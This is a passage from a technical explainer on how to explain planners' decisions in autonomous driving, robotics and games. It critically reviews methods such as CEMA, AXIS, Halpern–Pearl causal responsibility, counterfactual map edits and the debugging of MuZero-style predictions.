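The researchers then made the lane-change scene more crowded, with two extra lanes and 20 vehicles. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest among 180 features, most of them irrelevant. They also repeated the analysis with sets of 5 to 100 variants, drawing 50 random sets of each size. The analysis identified the right causes even with small sets, though less clearly. Being able to use small sets matters if an explanation is needed quickly while the car is driving.

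In another test, the researchers made the predictions about other drivers less and less informative, until every goal was almost equally likely. The weights barely changed. The researchers count this as a strength, since CEMA could then work with a poor prediction system. But it doesn't fit well with Quillien and Lucas's psychological model, in which the probabilities help determine which cause people choose. A likely reason is that a logistic regression weight measures how strongly the lane change depends on the braking, while a correlation also depends on how often the braking occurs. If so, CEMA doesn't select causes quite the way people do.

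Two surveys compared CEMA's explanations with human ones. In the first, 54 people watched animations of four driving scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. They wrote 408 explanations, from which the researchers selected 25 good ones for each scene. In the second, 200 people rated a mixture of these and CEMA's explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings of the two kinds did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.21). This is a good result for CEMA, since the human explanations had been selected for quality.

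Half the participants in the second survey saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that the car had produced them. The paper states that without this highlighting, CEMA's explanations did significantly better than human ones, but its statistical estimates don't support that. With highlighting, the estimated averages for people with no experience of automated driving were 3.31 for CEMA's explanations and 3.15 for human ones. Without it, both were about 3.1, so any advantage may have come from the highlighting.

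People who saw the explanations before answering questions about trust rated their trust in self-driving cars about 0.1 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who answered first. Trust was low in both groups. Human ratings don't show whether the explanations were faithful.

### When simulated variants mislead

CEMA's method for finding an action's purpose comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. In a simulation, the planner's choice can depend on the traffic. If it changes lane mostly when the vehicle ahead slows down, the variants with a lane change will also be the ones with worse traffic. Here are the same 100 invented variants with travel times added:

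| Vehicle ahead | Ego vehicle | Variants | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Changes lane | 63 | 15 s |
| Slows down | Stays in lane | 7 | 20 s |
| Holds its speed | Changes lane | 6 | 13 s |
| Holds its speed | Stays in lane | 24 | 12 s |

When the vehicle ahead slows down, changing lane saves five seconds. Yet the average travel time is 14.8 seconds with a lane change and 13.8 seconds without one, so an explanation based on these averages would wrongly show the lane change adding a second, when its purpose was to save time. CEMA's published results correctly show the lane change reducing travel time, but the general method doesn't rule out this error. A safer method would simulate each traffic future twice, once with the lane change and once without.

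The mechanistic reasons have a related problem. Quillien and Lucas note that a correlation across variants measures a causal effect only if the outcome can't influence the supposed cause and no third factor influences both. The feature "slower than the ego vehicle" probably breaks the first condition. If the car stays behind a slowing vehicle, it has to slow down too, and their speeds become similar. If it changes lane, it keeps its speed, so the other vehicle is slower by comparison. The difference in speed is therefore partly a result of the lane change. The planner's actual reason was that the other vehicle would have held the car up, although "It will be slower than us" is a reasonable thing to tell a passenger.

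Two possible causes can also be hard to separate when a third factor produces both. For example, a driver who intends to turn right will both slow down and turn. If every simulated vehicle that slows also turns right, CEMA can't separate their effects, however many variants it runs. Someone would have to simulate a vehicle that slows down and then goes straight.

The choice of variants also affects what the results mean. IGP2 gives some goals almost no chance, so Gyevnar and colleagues raise the low probabilities so that these goals can appear. For a driver with two possible goals, their formula changes probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent to 90 and 10 per cent. This helps show how the car would respond to an unlikely event, but an explanation system must not report the 10 per cent as the planner's own prediction. CEMA also leaves out anything that happened more than five seconds before the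 question, so it can't trace a lane change to an earlier event.

Finally, CEMA can name only causes that its programmers have described as features. Its list of driving features leaves out the distance to the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and whether the next lane is free. Even a listed feature receives no weight if it is the same in every variant. If the next lane is always free, for example, CEMA doesn't mention it, though the decision depends on it. A passenger may prefer this omission, but an engineer who wants to know how much the free lane mattered has to simulate a vehicle in that lane.

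### Letting a language model choose the changes

An engineer can avoid many of these problems by deliberately changing one thing at a time. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model choose the changes. Their system, AXIS, gives the model a description of the scene and the user's question, and lets it send four kinds of query to a simulator:

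| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |
| What if | Makes a vehicle perform a chosen manoeuvre from a given time |
| Remove | Reruns the scene without a given vehicle |
| Add | Reruns the scene with an extra vehicle |

After each query, AXIS converts the result, including the reward components, into text, and the language model writes a provisional explanation. The model can then send another query or stop. The limit is ten rounds, but most of the models tested stopped after about five on average. The model then writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

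In one example, a user asks about a lane change. A "what" query shows that vehicle 1 was merging into the car's lane. When the model removes vehicle 1, the car stays in its lane, so vehicle 1's presence was a cause. When the model keeps vehicle 1 and makes the car stay in its lane, safety and efficiency get worse, so the purpose of the lane change was to avoid those losses. The model also looks up vehicle 2's behavior and infers that it had no influence because it was giving way. This inference is much weaker, since a vehicle that gives way can still affect what a planner does, and the model didn't test it by removing vehicle 2.

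The simulator is based on IGP2, so the language model doesn't have to predict how the planner would react to a change. The language model still selects what to test and interprets the results.

The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. Five scenes had normal traffic, two included a driver who behaved irrationally, and three included vehicles hidden from view. They used five language models, all since surpassed by newer ones, and compared each model's explanations with and without the simulator.

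Another language model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human judges. It compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also gave a preference score, which combined ratings for completeness, satisfaction, detail and trustworthiness. Then it used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. In the results below, the first number is for the model alone and the second is with AXIS. (The paper's description of its methods lists o1 instead of o4-mini.)

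| Language model | Correctness | Preference | Goal predicted (%) | Next action predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

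Correctness improved for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Preference fell for three models, and so did prediction of the next action. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of next actions, slightly more than it did with DeepSeek-R1's explanations using AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge.

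These differences are less certain than they look, because all the percentages in the table are consistent with a test of just 22 questions. On a test that size, a rise from 59 to 73 per cent would mean three more correct answers.

The comparison also favours AXIS. Its scores come from its best round, which the researchers picked using the judge's ratings for preference and correctness, while the model alone had only one attempt. If the judge's scores for equally good explanations varied at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five would score almost 0.6 points higher on average than a single attempt, nearly as much as the largest gain in correctness. Explanations from individual rounds did sometimes beat the model alone, so selection may not account for all of the improvement. But a system in a real car would have no expert answer to help it find its best round.

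Part of the fall in preference may come from using a language model as the judge. When the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it often marked explanations down for leaving out raw data, such as exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary. They did not compare its scores with human ratings, and they recommend that future work do so.

A simulator can test only the changes that a person or model proposes, and AXIS did worst where the cause was hard to think of. In one scene, a vehicle with priority stops. The car infers that another vehicle must be hidden behind a building, and stops as well. The researchers had told the language models that there might be hidden vehicles, but the models either missed them as causes or treated every other vehicle as hidden. In the scenes with an irrational driver, the models never proposed making a vehicle behave irrationally.

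The models also misused some of their results. DeepSeek-V3 used "what if" and "remove" less than the others, and its explanations with AXIS scored lowest for correctness. In the seventh round, Llama removed a vehicle it had not tested before and based its explanation only on that result, ignoring its earlier ones. Its scores dropped, then mostly recovered in the next round.

### Causes that hide behind other causes

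Removing one thing at a time fails when an action has two sufficient causes. Suppose a planner brakes whenever a pedestrian is in the road or the traffic light is red, and both are true. The car still brakes if we only remove the pedestrian or only turn the light green, so the two tests would suggest that neither mattered.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) deals with such cases by using a formal definition of cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a feature is a cause if changing it would change the action, possibly after changing some other features, as long as those other changes alone would not change the action. In the example, the car still brakes if we turn the light green, but no longer brakes if we then remove the pedestrian, so the pedestrian was a cause. By the same reasoning, the red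 light was also a cause.

The other features that have to change are called the witness set, *W*. The more of them there are, the less responsibility the cause receives:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+|W|}$$

The pedestrian and the light each have a responsibility of 1/2. If the light had been green all along, the pedestrian's responsibility would have been 1.

Nashed and colleagues apply this definition to planners that use a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. They represent the planner's calculation as a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One version of the model includes the features of the current state and keeps the planner's policy fixed. It can show whether the car would still have changed lane if the vehicle ahead had been faster. Another version includes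 the rewards, transition probabilities and value estimates, and recalculates which action is best. It can show, for example, that the car changed lane because its forward model predicted that the other driver would probably brake. CEMA and AXIS change the traffic but not the planner's rewards, so they can't test how the rewards affected the decision.

The answer still depends on the definition of cause. Suppose the planner brakes the car if there is a pedestrian in the road, or if the road is wet and a cyclist is close. Right now there is a pedestrian and the road is wet, but there is no cyclist. Halpern and Pearl's original definition makes the wet road a cause, because if we replace the pedestrian with a cyclist, the car brakes on a wet road but not on a dry one. Their updated definition also requires the car to keep braking on the wet road if we make only part of that replacement. If we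 remove the pedestrian without adding the cyclist, the car stops braking, so the wet road is not a cause. The updated definition gives the more sensible answer here. Nashed and colleagues' method works with both definitions, and they see no reason from first principles to prefer one.

These methods explain why a planner chose an action, but not why the action turned out as it did. For example, if a robot slips on ice, a causal model of its planner can show why the robot took that route, but not why it slipped this time.

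Nashed and colleagues report that participants in their user studies strongly preferred the framework's explanations to those from existing methods. The framework's main drawback is how much computation it needs. With 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion ways to choose a set of possible causes and a separate witness set, before considering what values they might take. CEMA's crowded scene had 180 features. Gyevnar and colleagues avoided structural causal models partly because of the computation, and partly because the model may need rebuilding whenever the situation changes. Nashed and colleagues do build a new graph for each state when they analyse rewards and transitions.

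For larger problems, the MeanRESP algorithm tests a random sample of possible causes and witness sets and averages the responsibility scores. With enough samples, the result approaches the exact answer. The engineer has to decide which values to sample from, and a range that leaves out an important situation can miss an important cause.

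## What would have had to be different for the system to act otherwise?

A passenger who asks why the car didn't follow the vehicle ahead may want to know what would have happened if it had. The planner's saved rollout for following shows this. But the passenger may also want to know what situation would have made the car follow. Finding out requires starting from the expected action, the foil, and searching for a situation in which the planner would have chosen it. Simulations used to find causes instead start by changing the situation, then show what the planner does.

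We can answer this for the lane change with arithmetic on the invented scores. Changing lane scored 12 and following scored 9. Each percentage point of crash risk lowered the score by one point, so the planner would have followed if the predicted risk of changing lane had been above 5 per cent instead of 2. It would also have followed if it had predicted more than 140 metres of progress behind the other vehicle instead of 110. These answers are correct but abstract, since they don't describe traffic that would lead to such predictions.

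### Generating the missing situation

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate a picture of the situation in which the agent would have acted otherwise. Alongside the usual world model, they train a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it.

Their system is a version of DreamerV3, which learns from recorded sequences of images and actions. To train the reverse model, the researchers copy these recordings, remove the rewards and reverse each sequence. They also shift the actions by one step so that each image stays paired with the action that produced it. The network then learns to predict the next image in the reversed sequence, which is the one that came before in the original recording.

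To get an explanation, the user names the action they expected. The forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model works back from that outcome to an earlier state that fits the action. The user sees this earlier state as an image and can compare it with the state the system actually faced.

It may seem odd that a model trained without rewards can show what the system would prefer. Bayes' rule suggests why it can. If action *a* led to state *s′*, the probability that the earlier state was *s* is proportional to a product:

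$$\Pr(s \mid s', a) \;\propto\; \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\,\times\,\Pr(a \mid s)\,\times\,\Pr(s)$$

The first factor is how likely the action is to lead from *s* to *s′*. The second is how often the system took that action in *s* during training, and the third is how often it was in *s*. A model that has learned these frequencies will tend to generate familiar states in which the system often took the action. It won't necessarily find the smallest change to the real situation, and the system might not take the action in the generated state. An engineer can check whether it does by feeding that state back to the system.

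Singh and colleagues tested the images on 70 people, who watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that knowing how to make real coffee wouldn't help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed one thing in the robot's surroundings. Participants had to pick the right object from four options and the right description of what had happened to it from another four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the robot should have faced.

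| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images (%) | Correct without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8 | 42.4 |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2 | 27.3 |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| All scenarios | 64.9 | 26.5 |

The images more than doubled the success rate, and participants who saw them took no longer to answer. In the hardest scenario, however, only 10 of the 37 participants with images found the cause, compared with 1 of the 33 without.

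The robots in this study were unusually easy to explain. The researchers deliberately overfitted them by training them in surroundings that never changed, so that they would fail when something did. The generated images therefore showed roughly what the place used to look like, and participants could look for what had changed. An ordinary picture of the original layout might have helped just as much, but the study didn't include that comparison. A robot trained in many different kitchens would have no single familiar layout to show. The researchers hope users could correct a robot by changing its surroundings, but did not test this.

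DreamerV3 also acts from a learned policy instead of comparing candidate actions, so the results apply to planners only by analogy. An engineer could at least run a planner on the generated state and check whether the foil gets the best score, and by how much.

Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, build this check into the search. Their small wheeled robot also uses a learned policy, whose input includes 180 distance readings from a laser scanner. Their program can search for what would make the robot reverse, for example, by placing imaginary circles and rectangles around it, calculating the readings they would produce and feeding these to the policy. It keeps the layouts that bring the action closest to the desired one, varies them and tries again. An existing method that altered the readings directly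 produced noise that didn't resemble any real room. Layouts made of simple shapes can be built, and the researchers recreated some with cardboard boxes. Since the search needs only the robot's responses, it should work for a planner too.

### Changing the planner's predictions

A planner with a learned model can also choose badly in an ordinary situation because its predictions are wrong. It is then more useful to ask which predictions would have had to be different.

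*Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (Stein, 2021) addresses this question for a robot looking for a goal in a building it has only partly seen. For each unexplored opening, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the probability that it leads to the goal and the cost of exploring it. From these estimates, the planner calculates the expected cost of exploring the openings in different orders and chooses the order with the lowest.

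Suppose the robot enters a classroom, and someone asks why it didn't follow the hallway. The program adjusts the neural network in small steps until the hallway plan scores better than the classroom plan, then reports the most important changes in the network's estimates. In Stein's example, the robot would have followed the hallway if it had given the classroom a 10 per cent chance of leading to the goal instead of 90, and the hallway a 95 per cent chance instead of 75. An engineer can see that 90 per cent is far too high for a classroom. The explanation is faithful because it describes changes to the estimates the planner used to choose.

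In each of 50 simulated trials where the robot had done badly, Stein corrected one decision by keeping the adjusted network that the explanation described. Overall performance improved by more than 25 per cent. No people took part, so the tests show that the explanations contain enough information to correct the robot, but not that a person could use it. Stein warns that the network may learn artificially high probabilities because they make the robot behave better. A user who took "90 per cent" to mean nine times out of ten would then be misled. The method also assumes that the building has no loops, which is often false.

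### Why this route and not mine?

In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues consider why a planner failed to find a trajectory for a robot, and why it chose trajectory A when the user expected B. B may score worse on the planner's objective or break a constraint such as a speed limit. Furniture may be in the way, or the robot's arm may be too short. The planner may also have failed to find B.

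In one example, a planner had ten seconds to find a way for a robot to reach a shelf. It took the robot around one side of a table, but the user had expected the other side. When the researchers reran the planner with more time, it found a route like the user's after about 30 seconds. They explained that the planner would have chosen this route with a 30-second limit, so nothing in the room would have had to change. However, this planner samples routes at random, so one rerun is weak evidence that 30 seconds would be enough next time.

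Users can also ask about impossible movements. When a user drew a trajectory that hit an object, the program found a similar one without a collision and prompted the user to confirm whether they meant that one.

If the answer lies in the map, inverse optimisation can find it. A route planner normally takes the costs as given and looks for the cheapest path. The inverse problem takes the user's path *B* as given and looks for the costs closest to the real ones that would make *B* the cheapest:

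$$\min_{w'} \sum_j |w'_j - w_j| \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{cost}(B) \le \text{cost}(P) \text{ for every path } P$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the real cost of section *j* of the map and *w′*ⱼ is the changed cost. The condition uses the changed costs for every path.

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (2021), apply this to a robot for which easy ground costs 1 unit per metre and hard ground, such as stairs, costs 8. Suppose this robot can reach an office by two routes:

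| Route | Easy ground | Stairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 60 m | none | 60 |
| Stairs | 20 m | 10 m | 20 + 80 = 100 |

The robot takes the corridor, and a user asks why it didn't take the stairs. If we changed the planner's penalty for stairs in general, it would have to fall from 8 to below 4 per metre for the robot to take them. A robot that climbs better might have a penalty that low.

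The researchers' method changes the map instead, relabelling as few areas as possible. If the map divides the routes into two-metre sections, relabelling one section of stairs as easy ground lowers the stairs route's total by 14 units. Two changes would bring the total down to 72, which is still too high, and three would bring it down to 58. The robot would therefore have taken the stairs if three of the five sections had been easy ground, perhaps because someone had built a ramp.

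This answer is not unique. Turning three sections of the corridor into hard ground would also make the robot take the stairs, by raising the corridor's cost to 102. Changing any three of the 35 sections (five of stairs and 30 of corridor) has the same effect, so there are 6,545 equally small answers. On a real map of a campus in Barcelona, with many alternative routes, Brandão and colleagues found between one and 22 answers per question. Showing them all may not help. In a study of 19 people with experience of planning algorithms, those who saw one answer per question had a median accuracy of about 80 per cent at guessing which of two paths was faster. Those who saw every answer had a median of about 65 per cent, much the same as people who only learned each path's cost. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so this result is only suggestive.

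A map contains too many paths to compare *B* with each one, so the paper's faster method starts with only the path the planner chose and finds the smallest change that makes *B* score better. If a third path now scores best, the method adds that path to the comparison and solves the problem again. This took under two seconds even when the answer involved 37 changes. Sometimes no relabelling can make *B* score best, for instance because it is too long a detour. The program can then offer an explanation for a similar path.

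### Closed roads and slow bridges

Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, use the same approach on roads in central London. Their program can change closures, one-way restrictions, congestion and speed limits. When they asked why the navigation system didn't take a more direct path, the program's explanation was that Endell Street was closed and part of Long Acre was one-way.

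*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) starts from empty roads rather than today's traffic. The method looks for a small set of delays that would be enough to make today's route the fastest, even if traffic flowed freely everywhere else. For a trip in Seattle, where many roads may be busy at once, this gives the simple explanation that the driver should take I-90 because traffic is heavy on the Route 520 bridge.

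That is a good reason for the route, but clearing the bridge wouldn't necessarily change it. In the researchers' small example, a direct road takes 100 minutes (the unit is added here). The alternative is to take one of several parallel roads and then a connecting road. Each road in the alternative takes 49 minutes when empty and 51 in traffic, so the whole trip takes 98 minutes on empty roads and 102 today. The delay on the connecting road is enough to explain the direct route, because it alone raises the alternative to 100 minutes, which is no faster. But if only the connecting road were cleared today, the parallel roads would still be slow and the alternative would still take 100 minutes, so a driver who wants to know what would have changed the route needs a different answer.

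### Changing the problem itself

Sometimes a user wants a plan with a certain property but has no particular plan in mind. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the fewest changes to a planning problem that would make such a plan possible. They consider changes to the starting situation, the goal or the conditions under which an action is allowed.

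In one example, a truck has to deliver meat to a butcher's shop and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk to the depot. No plan exists, so the user has nothing to compare. In the counterfactual scenario, the driver starts at the depot.

An existential scenario ensures that at least one plan has the desired property, and a universal scenario ensures that every plan does. If the user wants the truck to return to the depot after its deliveries, some plans already include the return, but the planner may choose one that doesn't. Adding the return to the goal forces every plan to include it. For a planner that scores its candidates, the most useful guarantee would be that the best-scoring plan has the property, which is stronger than the existential guarantee but weaker than the universal one.

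Gigante and colleagues consider six versions of the problem and prove that five are in the same complexity class as finding a plan. This is encouraging, but the result concerns the worst case, and they leave efficient algorithms to future work.

### Which changes are worth reporting?

A useful answer should involve few changes, all of them possible. Gigante and colleagues let the user rule out impossible situations, such as a truck being in two places at once. When Alsheeb and Brandão asked why a route didn't pass through a certain point, a simple method gave an answer with 11 changes, and a longer search reduced this to four. But a possible change can still be a strange one to suggest. For example, one of the four reasons was that the Strand, a main road, "is not closed to traffic".

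The user should also be able to make the change. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) makes this the first test in its system for smart homes, which follow fixed rules and don't plan. The system discards changes nobody can make, such as a change in the weather, if there are others the user can make. It allows at most three changes and favors those with few side effects. In a study with 17 participants, people liked these explanations more when they could act on them, but preferred a plain statement of the cause when short of time.

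In the researchers' main example, Alice wants her living room dark, but the lamp is on. One rule turns it on after 5 p.m., another turns it on after sunset, and a third turns it off when the room is empty. The system's answer is "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." Alice can leave, but that is little help if she wants to sit in the dark. The answer also appears to be wrong. The 5 p.m. rule has priority 4, the empty-room rule 3 and the sunset rule 2, so a rule that turns the lamp on outranks the one that turns it off, whether higher or lower numbers take precedence. Applying the proposed change and rerunning the rules would have revealed the mistake, and an engineer can check an answer about a planner in the same way.

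Different people asking for an explanation can change different things. The passenger in the lane-change example can't make the vehicle ahead speed up, but could change how much progress matters if the car had a setting for it. Otherwise, an engineer could change the weight. The car would have followed the vehicle ahead if progress had counted for less than a quarter as much.

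## Can the simulated futures be trusted as reasons?

A wrong prediction can still be the true reason for a planner's choice, as when a car brakes because it predicted that a pedestrian would step out, but the pedestrian never does. An engineer who compares the prediction with what happened can see which part of the system to repair, while someone who saw only the braking might not suspect a fault.

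### Looking for mistakes in a strategy game

Lam and colleagues tested whether experts could find such faults by reading a planner's search trees. The planner played Tug of War, a game the researchers built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player defends one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there, and each building produces one fighting unit per wave. The units march towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

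The planner has three learned parts. One ranks the possible purchases, one predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and one estimates the chance of winning from a given state. At each decision, the planner simulates its 20 most promising purchases against 10 possible purchases by the opponent. From each resulting state, it simulates one more step, with five of its own purchases against three of the opponent's. This gives 3,200 predicted states, all within one minute of game time. The planner then picks the purchase with the highest estimated chance of winning if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

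People can read these states because each one lists the bases' health, the buildings, and the number of units in each part of each lane. The researchers' interface drew them as small maps. It first showed the line of play the planner rated best, and users could then open the alternatives.

Five people who had developed the software or designed the planner spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games it had lost. They learned little from the early decisions, because nearly every purchase seemed equally likely to win. They learned more from moments just before the estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and from moments when the estimates varied a lot between purchases.

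In one tree, a nearly destroyed base had more health 30 seconds later, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had two units called immortals but no building that could produce them. The team also compared two futures in which neither player had bought anything in the bottom lane. The unit counts there should have matched, but they differed.

Another error affected the ranking of purchases. The planner predicted that one of its bases would fall to about zero health, which should have ended the game. But it simulated another wave, and its value function assigned some chance of winning to a position that could not exist. The search passed this value back up the tree, so a losing line of play ranked above one that was arguably better.

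After a person noticed the first example of the health error, the team wrote a script to look for others in six lost games. In four of them, the planner had predicted a rise in a base's health at its last decision before losing. Some of the predicted rises were over 10 per cent.

The study is good evidence that experts can find faults in predictions they can read. It is weaker evidence that these faults caused the losses, because the team neither examined games the planner won nor repaired the model and played again. An error in the tree is a reason for the choice only if the planner would have ranked a different purchase first without it. An engineer could test this by correcting the impossible state and recalculating the tree.

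### Testing predictions by the thousand

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned the script into a general tool in *Beyond Value*. The user writes a rule that the predictions should never break, and the tool searches a database of saved trees for violations. A rule can concern a single state or the change from one state to the next. It can also test a symmetry. For example, swapping everything in the top and bottom lanes should swap the chances of winning in each.

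The developers tried the tool on one lost game, which contained 103,520 predicted state changes. The enemy's top base gained health in 26,540 of these, about a quarter, while the planner's own top base gained health in only 2,403. Seven graduate students who were new to the game then wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions. The researchers judged 98 of the rules to be logically sound and 12 to be reasonable grounds for suspicion. The other 16 rested on mistaken assumptions.

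Yet this planner won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against programs that didn't plan. One possible reason is that an error doesn't change the ranking if it raises every candidate's score equally. Other errors are too small to matter, such as a prediction the tool highlighted because it raised a base's health from 1,991 points to 1,994, out of a maximum of 2,000. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how badly a planner chooses. Rules of this kind also miss predictions that are possible but wrong, such as that a pedestrian will step into the road.

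### Correcting a robot's estimates

Stein's navigation program can reveal a faulty estimate and also correct it, because the robot can keep using the adjusted neural network that produced the explanation.

In one simulated maze, a green path on the floor marked the only way to the goal, but the robot headed for a different opening. Its network estimated a 98 per cent chance that this opening led to the goal, and an 86 per cent chance for the marked one. According to the explanation, the robot would have followed the green path if those estimates had been 36 per cent and 94 per cent respectively and the estimated distances had been slightly different.

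Even 36 per cent is far too high for an opening that can't lead to the goal. The program stops adjusting the network as soon as the robot's choice changes, so it finds estimates that produce a better decision but may not be accurate.

In Stein's 50 bad trials, set in simulated university buildings, the correction succeeded 43 times when the program could change every estimate and 37 times when it could change only the four most important ones. Even when it could change every estimate, the robot travelled an average distance of 93, compared with 85 for a simple planner that treated all unexplored space as empty. This comparison is unfavourable to the learned planner because Stein chose the trials where it did worst relative to the simple one. Over 1,000 ordinary trials, the learned planner travelled about 9 per cent less than the simple one.

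In these tests, a program with access to the whole map selected which of the robot's choices to correct. A person looking at the same explanation might not know that the robot was wrong.

### When nobody can read the predicted state

Tug of War states list things like buildings and health, and Stein's estimates are probabilities and distances, but planners with latent states, such as PlaNet, predict only lists of numbers. *Beyond Value* acknowledges that its rules can't test such planners, because nobody can reliably translate the numbers into facts a rule could mention.

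*LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that scores each candidate action by the distance between two lists of 192 numbers, one for the predicted outcome and one for the goal. These lists are "vectors no one can look at". An engineer could save every candidate, prediction and distance, and know exactly why the controller chose one candidate, but still have no idea what the robot was predicted to do.

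The usual remedy is a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images. LePlanner trained its decoder afterwards, and the controller never uses the decoder's images. If an image looks wrong, either the world model made a bad prediction or the decoder translated a good one badly. In a simple environment with two rooms, the decoder reproduced new images almost perfectly, so strange images could be attributed to the world model. In PushT, a task in which a T-shaped block has to be pushed into place, the decoder showed roughly where the block was, but it was not accurate enough for a blurred image to count as evidence of a blurred prediction.

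*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports a similar problem. In pictures of a robot's predicted future, irrelevant blocks were missing or in the wrong place, and the researchers think the decoder made up the misplaced ones. An explanation that used such a picture could show the user an object that played no part in the planner's prediction.

To check whether the encoder or decoder introduces errors, an engineer can encode a real image, decode it without running the forward model, and compare the result with the original. If the block is in a different place in the decoded image, the error comes from the encoder or decoder.

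### Right about value, wrong about the world

Some models are not even meant to depict the future. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. Planners commonly improve a value estimate *v* with a calculation called a Bellman update:

$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

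Here *a* is the action that a policy takes in state *s*, and *s′* is the next state according to the model. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always produce the same updates, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose the vehicle ahead is equally likely to brake hard or speed up. For the car behind it, braking scores 0 and speeding up scores 10, so the average is 5. A model could predict that the vehicle will always slow gently, which also scores 5. The planner would then get the right value from a future that never happens. The explanation "The car changed lane because it predicted that the vehicle ahead would slow gently" would be faithful to the planner's computation, but a passenger would learn nothing true about the traffic from it.

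The model would fail if it also had to get a second value right. If the car's fuel economy scored 2 after hard braking and 10 after speeding up, the average would be 6, while gentle slowing might score 9. The more policies and value functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the limit only the true model remains. Training a model to predict several reward components separately should therefore make its futures somewhat more realistic and the scores easier to explain.

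### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero, the game-playing program, is the best-known planner of this type. It searches a tree of latent states and is trained to predict rewards, values and the actions that its own search will favour, but not what the screen or board will look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this training as an attempt to learn a value-equivalent model.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero only partly succeeds in learning to predict the rewards of its actions. The researchers trained 80 copies of the program on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the model's predicted rewards for series of actions with the real rewards. The errors were close to zero for short series but grew steadily as the length increased to 5 or 10 steps, the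 lengths used in training. They were also larger for series of actions that the program was unlikely to take.

MuZero normally avoids much of this problem, because a learned policy steers its search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. In experiments without this guidance, planning with the model's predicted rewards alone failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout.

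People tend to ask "why not" questions about an action because the system didn't take it. If the system rarely takes such actions, its predictions about them are the least reliable. Running more simulations of such an action reduces the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't correct a model trained on few examples of what the action leads to.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder to see what its search was simulating. Adding the decoder hardly changed how well MuZero played. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions were accurate for the first few simulated moves and blurred after about 20. In video games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared much sooner.

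One Gomoku tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point, and a line in which White got five in a row after Black had won. Continuing past the end of the game had distorted the ranking in Tug of War, but in Gomoku MuZero's value estimates stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end. So an impossible state in a tree is a reason to check the values that depend on it, but it does not by itself show that the planner chose badly.

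The search also corrects some errors by averaging. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so the average of several values was more accurate than a single one. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the program played worse once it ran thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors from deeper in the tree built up.

### Why predictions go wrong

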